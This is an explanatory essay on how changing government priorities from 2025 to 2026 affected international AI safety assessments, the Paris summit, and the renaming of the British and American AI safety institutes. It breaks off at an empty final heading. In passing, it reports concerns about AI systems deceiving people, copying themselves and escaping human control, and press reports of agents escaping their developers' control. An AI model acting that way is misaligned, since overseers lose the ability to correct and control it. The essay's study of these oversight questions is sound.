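# Changing government priorities since 2025 and the survival of international AI assessments

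## The international AI assessments and the governments behind them

International AI assessments are reports in which experts from many countries summarize for governments what researchers know about the abilities and dangers of artificial intelligence. The two main series are the International AI Safety Report (the Report) and the reports of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel). The British government started the Report in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired it since then. The United Nations General Assembly created the UN panel in August 2025.

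Governments commission international AI assessments, lend them staff, nominate their advisers and give their findings a standing that a university report would not have. Any government or international body that does one of these things is a sponsor. In 2025 several sponsors shifted their focus from AI safety toward national security, economic competitiveness and faster adoption, and in the autumn of 2026 the demand for safety grew again. These changes matter because an assessment is most useful as a series. A minister who wants to know whether a danger has grown since last year needs both years' editions to cover roughly the same topics.

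### What a scientific assessment is

In a scientific assessment, appointed experts review and weigh existing research for policymakers, without running their own experiments or prescribing policy. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports supply a common factual basis for climate negotiations. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, said the founding of the IPCC inspired the AI assessment, according to the UK government's transcript, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

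A safety test, unlike an assessment of published studies, produces new evidence about one AI model, such as how much it helps someone planning a cyberattack. The governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, kept testing and assessment separate. The UK government (2023) announced a plan for testing models before and after release as one outcome of the summit and a "State of the Science" report as another. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union as supporters of the testing statement, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China, India and Brazil were not on that list, but all three supported the report. Nominating someone to read published studies is probably a smaller commitment for a government than joining its rivals in tests that touch on national security.

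An assessment is not binding, unlike a regulation, which companies can be penalised for breaking. A policy recommendation is not binding either, but making one means deciding what ought to happen, which the founders of the Report ruled out from the beginning. The experts were to inform policy and leave the choice of policy to others. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, describes the ideal as "policy-relevant" and "policy-neutral", meaning that the contents should bear directly on the decisions policymakers face without prescribing an answer, so that the scientists keep their credibility and stay out of international quarrels.

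This kind of neutrality is limited because choosing which risks to include already reflects a view of what matters. Pouget and colleagues point out that an assessment confined to the dangers of the most advanced systems may frustrate governments whose main worry is missing out on the technology, and they name China and France among the countries with ambitions to grow their own AI industries. A government can therefore object even to an assessment that makes no recommendations.

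### How the Report began and who decides what it contains

Sunak proposed a global expert panel in the week before the Bletchley summit, and the countries attending agreed to support it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), dated 2 November 2023, contains the founding mandate. Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio, a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board and winner of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), to summarise the best existing research on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models of the day, and to publish before the next summit. Twenty-nine countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union were listed as supporters.

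Three months later the UK government published the working rules in its *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The chair makes the final decisions on scope, writers and wording. Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members they and a few international organisations nominate. The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts, but it has no vote on the text. If its members cannot agree, the chair decides, and a member who still objects may have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

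The secretariat organises the writing, review and publication. Britain placed it inside its AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. The secretariat's staff recruit the writers, convene the panel, collect its comments and coordinate the resulting edits. They also advise the chair on making the text suitable for policymakers, which gives British officials some influence over presentation, though the chair can ignore the advice.

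At the IPCC, by contrast, representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and Pouget and colleagues estimate that the whole cycle takes five to seven years. All of the governments accept the resulting text, but critics have accused the IPCC of softening its forecasts to get their agreement. Bengio's arrangement is faster and gives the scientists more freedom, but governments have endorsed only the process, not the findings.

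Bengio, the chair, has thanked the British government more than once for agreeing that the scientists should have complete independence. That independence rested on an agreement with one government and on rules which that government had published, with no treaty or statute behind them. Pouget and colleagues criticise Britain for setting the procedures unilaterally, whereas in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) officials describe them as agreed between the chair and the panel. Each account may be true of a different time. The provisions on the chair's authority formally covered only the first two publications, and the British government was to review those provisions before any more appeared.

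The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024, in time for the second summit, in Seoul. Some 75 experts had produced it in about six months. It narrowed the subject to general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Bengio kept private companies out of the drafting at this stage to avoid conflicts of interest. The dispute procedure was first used when Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, objected that the tone was excessively negative. He feared policymakers would conclude that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever they did. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. Bengio printed both objections at the back, under Seoighe's name.

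By the first full edition, published on 29 January 2025, the number of experts had grown to 96. The text now also went to outside reviewers from civil society groups and from companies including Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. British officials state that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This seems fair in the sense that the writers could reject any comment. But companies and governments did have some effect, because the writers adopted some of their comments.

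### The UN panel and the Network

The UN panel began separately, with an advisory body on AI that the UN secretary-general set up in 2023. One of that body's proposals, an international scientific panel, went into the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. At the end of 2024 the panel had been promised but not yet created. Costa Rica and Spain then led the negotiation over its terms, which ended with the resolution of August 2025. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls the negotiation arduous. The panel has 40 members, including Bengio as one of its co-chairs, and must report every year. It published its first report on 1 July 2026, according to L'Express's *Rapport de l'ONU sur l'IA*.

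The Network is a group of national AI institutes, including AISI and its American counterpart. Governments formed it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and have since renamed it. It is not an assessment, but assessments draw partly on its members' testing, and it was once a candidate to take over the Report. In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues called it a "logical successor" to the British-led effort but warned that it faced institutional uncertainties.

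### Who supported what at the end of 2024

A government endorses an assessment by supporting it publicly, whether by nominating an adviser, letting its name stand on the list, or voting for the body. Endorsement does not mean agreement with every finding, as the disclaimer in each edition of the Report makes clear. By this measure, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) had broad support when its writing ended on 5 December 2024. Thirty countries had nominated an adviser, as had the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which had not been on the interim list. But the contributor lists and forewords of the two editions show that the depth of support varied a great deal.

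| Sponsor | Contribution to the Report by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The commission, most of the secretariat, ownership of the copyright, forewords, a nominee |
| South Korea | The Seoul summit as a stage for the interim edition, a foreword, a nominee |
| France | The coming Paris summit as a stage for the full edition, a joint foreword with Britain, a nominee |
| United States | A nominee from the Department of Commerce |
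| China | A nominee from the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| 25 other countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | A nominee each |

Britain did nearly all the practical work. Of the ten secretariat members Bengio lists in the full edition, eight worked at AISI and two at Mila, the Montreal AI institute with which he is affiliated. The project had also survived one change of government in Britain. Michelle Donelan, a Conservative minister, commissioned it and signed a foreword to the interim edition, and her Labour successor, Peter Kyle, signed the next one.

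The United States played a smaller part in the Report than its place in AI would suggest. It backed the Report at Bletchley and nominated Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, which also housed the US AI Safety Institute. Khan sat on the panel for both editions and was still listed when the full edition came out, nine days after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president. No American official appears in the secretariat. Many of the writers worked in the United States, at places such as Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Bengio had appointed them and they answered to no government. If the United States withdrew, the Report would therefore lose standing and a channel into the government of the country where most leading AI companies are based, but it would keep its staff and most of its authors. A British withdrawal would leave it without an office.

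The Report had no permanent host. In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues noted that its initial one-year mandate was running out and weighed three possible hosts: the Network; the OECD, which had a good record in such work but a restricted membership; and the International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific bodies with less geopolitical baggage but weaker funding. They wanted a fast annual assessment under independent scientists alongside a slower, broader UN process led by member states, and they thought Britain might have to keep running the Report in the meantime. In January 2025, Britain promised to provide the secretariat, with Bengio as chair for 2025, until the participating countries agreed on "a suitable long-term international home", but it set no deadline for that agreement.

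### How a sponsor can change its mind

A government that loses interest can drop its endorsement by not sending an adviser, and the writers carry on without it. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), lists more than 30 nominating countries and organisations, but not the United States. A missing name is weak evidence by itself, however, because officials change jobs and ministries are slow to replace them. The panel list of 4 July 2025, in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, showed both Australia and the Philippines as "awaiting nomination", and both were back in the 2026 edition. The rules also call for a review of the panel's membership after each summit, which gives every government a regular chance to leave without announcing it.

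Cutting money or staff does more damage, but only a sponsor that supplies them can do it, which for the Report means mainly Britain. A ministry can move half of an assessment's secretariat to other work while still praising the assessment.

A sponsor can also rename or narrow the work or the institution around it. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the renamed body housed the secretariat of the 2026 edition. A new name may change very little, or it may come with new instructions about which risks deserve attention. Comparing what the staff do before and after the change would show which is the case.

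The remaining possibility is open opposition, in which a government votes against an assessment or tries to turn other countries from it. The United States voted against the UN panel, and Trump used stronger language in September 2026, when he told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. Strictly, the remark does not apply to assessments, since they don't control AI, but officials elsewhere may read it more broadly if they are wondering whether a seat on a UN panel will annoy Washington.

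### Four tests of continuity

None of these moves alone determines whether an assessment survives. An assessment has continuity if it keeps publishing on time, keeps its scope and control of its text, and still has governments that use it. The Report's early history includes an example for most of these criteria.

- Output: the rules promised the second publication for the last quarter of 2024, and it appeared on 29 January 2025, a delay of four weeks.
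- Scope: the 2026 edition leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition covered.
- Control of the text: when the Irish nominee objected to the tone in 2024, he got a printed dissent and no veto.
- Use by governments: Australia's industry department presents the Report on its own website and names the Australian adviser, in the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025).

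A failed test does not show that a sponsor was to blame. Bengio attributes the narrower scope in 2026 to extensive consultation and a wish to complement the UN panel, and such reasons have to be weighed against the timing of any political pressure. Use is the hardest of the four to observe. Panel members have a duty to share and promote the findings at home, and a government web page shows that somebody did so, but not that a minister decided anything differently as a result.

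## The Paris summit of February 2025

The first full edition of the Report appeared twelve days before the summit it was written for. The AI Action Summit opened at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 February, with President Emmanuel Macron as host and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, as co-chair. It was the third summit in the series that Britain started at Bletchley Park, and the first since Trump's return to the White House.

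### From safety to action

In November 2023 the governments at Bletchley expected the whole summit series to be about safety. The UK Government wrote in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) that participants would return to their more ambitious ideas, such as requiring developers to prove a model safe before releasing it, at "forthcoming AI Safety Summits" in South Korea and France.

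South Korea and France both dropped the name "AI Safety Summit", and South Korea called its meeting the AI Seoul Summit. The French title, AI Action Summit, already appears in the Seoul texts of May 2024, which are collected in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). France had therefore chosen "action" over "safety" about half a year before Trump won the US election that November, and by then its working groups had been meeting since the summer.

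The agenda changed along with the name. Four of Bletchley's five objectives concerned the risks of frontier AI or ways to reduce them, and only the last was about using AI for good. In Seoul the ministers gave safety, innovation and inclusivity a chapter each. The Paris organisers set up five working groups, on public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance, and treated safety as part of trust. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three aims: wide access to independent, safe and reliable AI; systems that do less harm to the environment; and effective and inclusive global governance.

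The texts that governments agreed at each summit show the change most clearly. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Ministers in Seoul worried more specifically about models that could help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and about systems that could escape human control by deceiving people or copying themselves. They also planned to work out thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit.

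The summit's closing text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Élysée, the French president's office, 2025), does not mention thresholds, weapons or loss of control. The word "safe" appears mostly in lists of adjectives, for example between "ethical" and "secure". In the one short paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories commend the two earlier summits, "note" the voluntary commitments launched there, and promise to keep addressing the risks AI poses to the integrity of information.

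The actions announced at the summit were mostly economic and social. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany, Kenya and Nigeria, founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. Other plans included a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs and an observatory of AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency.

| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
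|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit |
| Priorities | Understanding and reducing the risks of frontier AI | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Access, jobs, sustainability, trust, global governance |
| Gravest dangers in the agreed text | Catastrophic harm from the most capable models | Help with chemical or biological weapons; systems that evade human oversight | Damage to the integrity of information |
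| Scientific assessment | The Report commissioned | Interim edition noted, further reports promised | Support for the future UN panel |
| Countries, besides the EU | 28 | 10 leaders; 27 ministers the next day | 61 |

### Vance's argument

Vice President JD Vance liked the change and wanted it to go further. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he told the leaders that safety had been the theme of an earlier conference and that he would talk about AI opportunity. He welcomed the "deregulatory flavor" of the discussions.

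Vance argued that strict rules could kill a young industry just as it was taking off and prevent a new industrial revolution on the scale of the steam engine. He said they would also protect the biggest companies, because small firms cannot afford the legal work. His example was the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which he said had led some firms to block European users altogether. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, he argued, governments should ask whether the public or the incumbent would benefit. He also described the EU's rules on online content as a way of keeping adults from opinions that a government considers misinformation.

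Instead of such rules, he wanted international arrangements that help companies build AI, and more power plants and chip factories. He wanted American technology to be the world's "gold standard" and the most powerful systems to be built in the United States with American chips. He promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias and that the government would include workers in major decisions. He also warned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes. He did not name China, but his mention of cheap, subsidised 5G equipment left little doubt that he meant it.

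The point about incumbents is probably the best part of this argument, but it hardly applies to the Report. It is a reason to distrust companies that lobby for rules only they can afford, but not academics who summarise published studies, and Bengio had kept companies out of drafting the interim edition. Vance did not mention the Report or any other assessment. Near the end of his speech he acknowledged that not all concerns about safety "go out the window".

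But Vance also assured his audience that AI would never replace human beings at work, a forecast about a question that Bengio's International AI Safety Report had just treated as open. Politicians who already feel sure of the answers are a greater danger to an assessment than politicians who attack it. A government that regards worry about safety as "hand-wringing", as Vance called it, has little use for a yearly summary of the risks.

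Commentators took the speech as a change of American policy. Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, read it as placing innovation above regulation and international accords. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised it for rejecting European-style precaution. The Associated Press (2025) saw a three-way rift between a hands-off United States, a regulating Europe and a China that expands AI through state-backed companies. Vance and Macron differed over rules but were close on the benefits of AI. The University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025) notes that Vance endorsed Macron's emphasis on opportunity.

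### Who signed and who did not

Counts of the signatories vary. On the day, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries. The Élysée press office's list has 58 numbered states but includes Estonia twice. By 13 February the count had settled at 61 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025). The signatories included China, India, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and all 27 EU members, as well as several international organisations and a company, Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models.

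The United States and Britain did not sign the summit statement. Deseret News (2025), citing Reuters, reported that Vance refused to sign it. He did not mention it in his speech, so the American reasons have to be inferred from his general argument. Some passages of the statement clearly conflict with that argument. The signatories called for more international coordination of AI governance, partly through the UN, and made environmental sustainability a priority. They also wanted to avoid market concentration, but Vance might have agreed with that, since he too warned against an industry dominated by giants.

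Britain's refusal is harder to explain, since it had hosted the first summit and joined both Seoul texts. One possible reason is that the Paris statement has almost nothing on national security, and Britain renamed AISI the AI Security Institute a few days later. The statement also has little on governance, where the signatories mostly take note of discussions in other forums and promise to avoid duplication.

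Britain, the Report's main sponsor, and the United States, which had the most powerful AI companies, both refused to sign the only text that the summit produced for governments to sign. Neither country withdrew from the Report, which kept its British secretariat and still listed an American adviser.

### What became of the Report in Paris

At the Seoul summit, ministers noted the Report's interim edition, looked forward to the final one in time for the French summit, and resolved to work together on further reports about AI risk. Ten national leaders and the EU went further, declaring that they intended to use "assessments such as the International AI Safety Report" to guide their policies. France, Britain and the United States endorsed both texts.

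The Paris statement does not mention the Report, although the French government had just signed a joint foreword to it with Britain. The signatories did not welcome the new edition, ask for another or discuss a permanent home for the Report. The only scientific assessment they named was the UN panel, which did not yet exist. They reaffirmed their commitment to creating it, as the Global Digital Compact had proposed, and to avoiding duplication among AI governance efforts. A government could later cite the commitment on duplication as a reason to drop the Report, though nothing suggests that the drafters intended this.

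The organisers came closest to acknowledging the Report in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. They credited Bletchley with starting an effort to build "a solid scientific consensus on artificial intelligence", and added that the time had come for open technical solutions and common standards. On this view, the science was the first step and others could now follow. But any consensus about AI goes out of date quickly. The Report's founders had understood this, and in the Bletchley Declaration governments undertook to build a shared understanding of the risks and to sustain it as the technology advanced.

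It is less certain whether any session discussed the Report. The week began on 6 February with a two-day scientific conference at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. The first day at the Grand Palais was filled with conferences and round tables, largely about solutions, and the heads of government met on the second. Neither the press kit nor the foreign ministry's programme lists a presentation of the Report. But both only outline each day, and the ministry counted more than a hundred side events on 11 February alone, so the Report may well have been discussed somewhere. It was at most a topic for specialists, because the leaders' statement gave it no further task.

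### The case for the wider agenda and the case against it

The organisers had a serious argument for a summit about more than frontier risks. By their count, only seven countries took part in all the major international initiatives on AI, and 119 took part in none. A summit on frontier risks mostly concerns the few countries where companies build frontier systems. For a government with no such companies, little computing power and hardly any data in its own languages, missing out on AI may be a more immediate danger than losing control of it. The organisers reported that people they consulted around the world did not want to be passive consumers of AI services. They also worried that a handful of private companies controlled the technology and that its energy demand was growing unsustainably.

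They could also claim broad participation. Paris drew more than a thousand people, compared with about 150 at Bletchley. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French officials who led the working group on that subject, describe seven months of meetings between 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. The disagreement over priorities was not new, as the British hosts had recorded at Bletchley that participants held a range of views about which risks should come first.

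The summit's organisers denied neglecting safety. They called it central to trust, planned to review leading developers' voluntary commitments, and held an exercise in which about 250 to 300 AI and cybersecurity specialists worked through simulated attacks.

The case against the Paris agenda is that the agreed text left out the gravest dangers raised at the earlier summits. The ministers in Seoul had already widened the agenda, writing at length about innovation, small businesses, developing countries and the environment, but they still covered biological weapons and systems that evade human control. The wider agenda alone therefore does not explain why the Paris text omitted these dangers.

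The Paris text may have been thinner than the Seoul text because 61 countries had to agree on it rather than 27. China, for instance, signed in Paris but not in Seoul. But China had also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophe, so the number and variety of signatories cannot be the whole reason. The host's interests seem to have mattered too. In the press kit, four pages on France's attractions for AI companies, including its plentiful nuclear electricity, come before the pages on the summit's aims. A government competing for data centres has an obvious motive to focus its summit on opportunities, much as Vance did in his speech.

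### A new host each time

The summits have no permanent staff and no standing agenda. The host chooses the title, the themes and the guests, and leads the drafting of the closing text. Governments' promises at one summit do not bind the host of the next. This is how a planned "AI Safety Summit" in France could become the AI Action Summit, and how the Seoul proposals on risk thresholds could be dropped without anyone having to explain why.

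The Report benefited from being tied to the summit series. Each summit gave the writers a firm deadline, and the ministers in Seoul wrote the Paris deadline into their own text. A gathering of heads of government also brings press attention that a scientific publication rarely gets alone. The tie becomes a problem when the host wants ministers to spend their time on other subjects. The chair can then adjust the scope to the year's theme, which may win readers but makes the editions harder to compare. Or he can keep the scope steady and accept that in some years the Report will get little attention at the summit, as happened in Paris.

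The French government could not, however, stop or shorten the Report, because Britain, rather than the summits, had commissioned it. This protected the text from the host, but it also left no one at the summit responsible for using it. Bengio could not expect the next audience to be more interested either. India chose another theme, "impact", for the summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The signatories in Paris had not named a next meeting in the series, as governments had done at Bletchley and Seoul. They looked ahead instead to events such as a summit in Kigali and the World AI Conference in China.

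The annual climate conferences also move from country to country, and each host favours certain topics. But the IPCC answers to a standing body of governments, which can order the next report regardless of the host's preferences. The Report had no comparable body to order its next edition.

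## The renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes

Three days after the Paris summit ended, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. The US government renamed its own AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and again in the autumn of 2026. The assessments need both bodies because AISI houses the Report's secretariat and the writers can draw on the test results that the two institutes publish. A government that narrows its institute's work or stops its publications therefore weakens the assessments, even without interfering with them directly.

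### Kyle's announcement in Munich

Kyle announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse.

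AISI gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) on problems such as people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. AISI would also begin working with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess the risks of frontier AI.

Under Kyle's changes, AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology, Kyle (2025) said that his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. He also said that he had instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed".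 Anyone can download and run an open model, while a closed one stays on its developer's computers.

Kyle used milder words in a written statement to Parliament on the same day, published as the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He wrote that AISI's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, and that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had always had. In the press release of 14 February, the government had made national security and protection from crime "founding principles" of British AI policy "from today". Ten days later Kyle told Parliament that they would "continue to be" a driving principle. The government presented the same change first as a fresh start and then as a better label for AISI's existing work. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, had supported the second account from the beginning, saying that the focus had been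 on security from the start.

Kyle may also have had the American government in mind. In Paris that same week, Vance had complained about European rules on online content and promised AI free of ideological bias. An American official was therefore most likely to distrust a foreign safety institute over bias and freedom of speech. In the written statement, Kyle also praised American companies for having "led the way in taking security risks seriously". But he never gave American opinion as a reason. He told Onwurah that the change brought AISI into line with what the public expects of such an organisation.

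### What AISI did afterwards

"The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," Kyle said in February 2025. Judging by the record up to late 2026, this was mostly true, apart from the additions he announced himself.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) kept working on the loss of human control over AI, though this would have been the obvious subject for a security institute to drop, since the danger needs no criminal or hostile state. Its website lists alignment and control among the things its technical staff work on. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, and control means keeping the systems in check even when they do not.

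At the end of November 2026 AISI's directors wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and AISI published the letter at his request. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warns that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The directors added that they "remain highly uncertain" about this. They also thought that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, had come much closer in recent months. They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these would be adequate for much more capable systems.

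The letter is good evidence that AISI still had people who understood the problem. It is weaker evidence about 2025, because by November 2026 the press had reported several cases of AI agents getting out of their developers' control, which gave any safety body reason to write to its prime minister. It is harder to establish how much of AISI's effort went into loss of control in the year after the renaming.

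Other research also went beyond a narrow reading of "security". AISI ran large experiments, published in *Science*, on how conversational AI persuades people. Persuasion has some connection with fraud and hostile propaganda, but it is less obviously a security matter than chemical weapons. A study of cyber abilities fits Kyle's instructions more closely. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open models from Chinese companies, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

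In October 2026 the British government promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts the American institute's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. That would give AISI roughly $80 million a year before the new funding.

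AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and is still growing quickly. Jade Leung, who helped set up AISI, stepped down as its chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

AISI's weak point is its legal status as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology rather than a separate public body. Kyle could therefore rename it in a speech and redirect it by instruction, and he informed Parliament ten days later. A later minister could do the same with less benign intentions. For now, AISI has political support. Burnham said in November that he would open its expertise to other countries, and he asked it to publish details of new international standards, according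 to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

### The objection from the AI Now Institute

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, sharply criticised the change. She was less concerned about bias than about defence. She thought the partnership with the defence laboratory meant that the government was turning its attention to the use of frontier AI by the military and the security services. She considered this use a security risk in itself, because the models have cyber vulnerabilities and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive training data from them.

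Khlaaf welcomed the signs that AISI might investigate such risks, but she feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would clear the systems for use before they were ready. She wanted safety evaluations to be independent of the government's partnerships with industry.

Kyle did not answer Khlaaf's objection in his letter or statement. He came closest in the written statement, where he described AISI's work as rooted in the strength of its partnerships with the leading companies, which allow the government to run scientifically informed tests. AISI advertises "priority access to top models" to its recruits, and it has that access because the companies cooperate. Khlaaf sees that cooperation as a reason to doubt the verdict.

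The government has given Khlaaf some grounds for suspicion. On the day of the renaming it also announced an agreement with Anthropic, a company whose models AISI evaluates, on using AI in public services. A different unit, Sovereign AI, negotiated the agreement, but both belong to the same government, which now wants something from the company. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million worth of access to their models for a new government laboratory on AI and biological threats. The letter to Burnham is evidence against her suspicion, because it clearly did not present AI as safe. But de Zoete and Burnikell were writing about AI in general, so the letter does not settle Khlaaf's worry about whether AISI would say no to a particular system that a ministry already wanted to use.

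### What the renaming did to the Report

The secretariat stayed where it was. Kyle did not mention it in any of his three texts of February 2025, and Britain's January 2025 promise to keep providing it remained in force. It is less clear whether the secretariat lost any staff because of the change, since the February announcements mention no staffing changes except the new criminal misuse team.

Kyle cited the Report in both texts of 24 February. He told Onwurah and Parliament that Bengio's report had warned of risks that come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain could not ignore these as it deployed AI in its economy and critical infrastructure. Governments rarely show how they use an assessment, but here Kyle relied on the Report to keep loss of control within AISI's scope when he narrowed the institute's label to security. This shows that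 the Report's sponsor had read it and found it convenient to quote, though it doesn't prove that he would have decided otherwise without it.

The renaming cannot have affected the text of the 2025 edition, which was finished in December 2024. The 2026 edition dropped bias, which Kyle had told AISI not to focus on, but it also dropped privacy, copyright and the environment, which he had not mentioned. Bengio's wish to complement the UN panel would account for all of these omissions. British officials may have encouraged the narrower scope, or may only have welcomed it, but the evidence that they caused it is weak.

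Bengio kept the word "safety" in the title of the International AI Safety Report, even though the AI Security Institute, which served as the Report's secretariat in 2026, had dropped it from its own name. This also suggests that the Report is independent.

AISI has meanwhile begun publishing its own series, the Frontier AI Trends Report. A government with such a report from its own staff might feel less need for the International AI Safety Report. That has not happened in Britain so far, and the two could also help each other, since the international report can draw on tests that AISI publishes.

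### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute had no power to compel anyone, but leading companies had voluntarily agreed to share details of their models, and in 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations was supposed to help it work out how to measure AI safety.

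On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that he would turn the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its title. Lutnick's reasons were quite different from Kyle's. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*) and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He said CAISI would evaluate and "enhance" American innovation in commercial AI systems while ensuring that they met national security standards.

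The argument is a little odd, because national security is also the reason for nearly everything CAISI does. Lutnick seems to have objected to the previous government's safety work as a whole, including its effect on what AI systems may say. Kyle said his institute had been working on the right things all along, but Lutnick presented the old institute as a mistake he was correcting.

He also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact with the federal government for testing and joint research. It was to review foreign AI systems and their possible effects on American interests, and to represent the United States in international discussions of AI governance. The current task list, on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's latest name, describes this international role more explicitly. The centre is to guard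 against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to work for American dominance of international standards.

The same list limits the tests. The centre's evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list does not include loss of human control. The centre is to look for covert, malicious behaviour, such as hidden backdoors, but the list mentions this only in connection with adversaries' systems. The word "demonstrable" matters because a test can show today whether a model helps someone write malicious code, but nobody can demonstrate in the same way that a future system will escape its operators. A summary of the scientific evidence has to cover such uncertain dangers as well as the proven ones.

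The word "safety" also disappeared from the consortium's name in May 2026, when NIST reopened it as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and invited new members, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The change followed a recommendation in Trump's AI Action Plan that the consortium develop measurements to promote AI development. Existing members have to sign an amendment accepting the new terms. The six new task groups still include one on risks and impacts, one on chemical and biological security, and one on the limitations of generative tools and their bias, a subject Kyle had removed from AISI's work.

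### The testing agreements and Executive Order 14409

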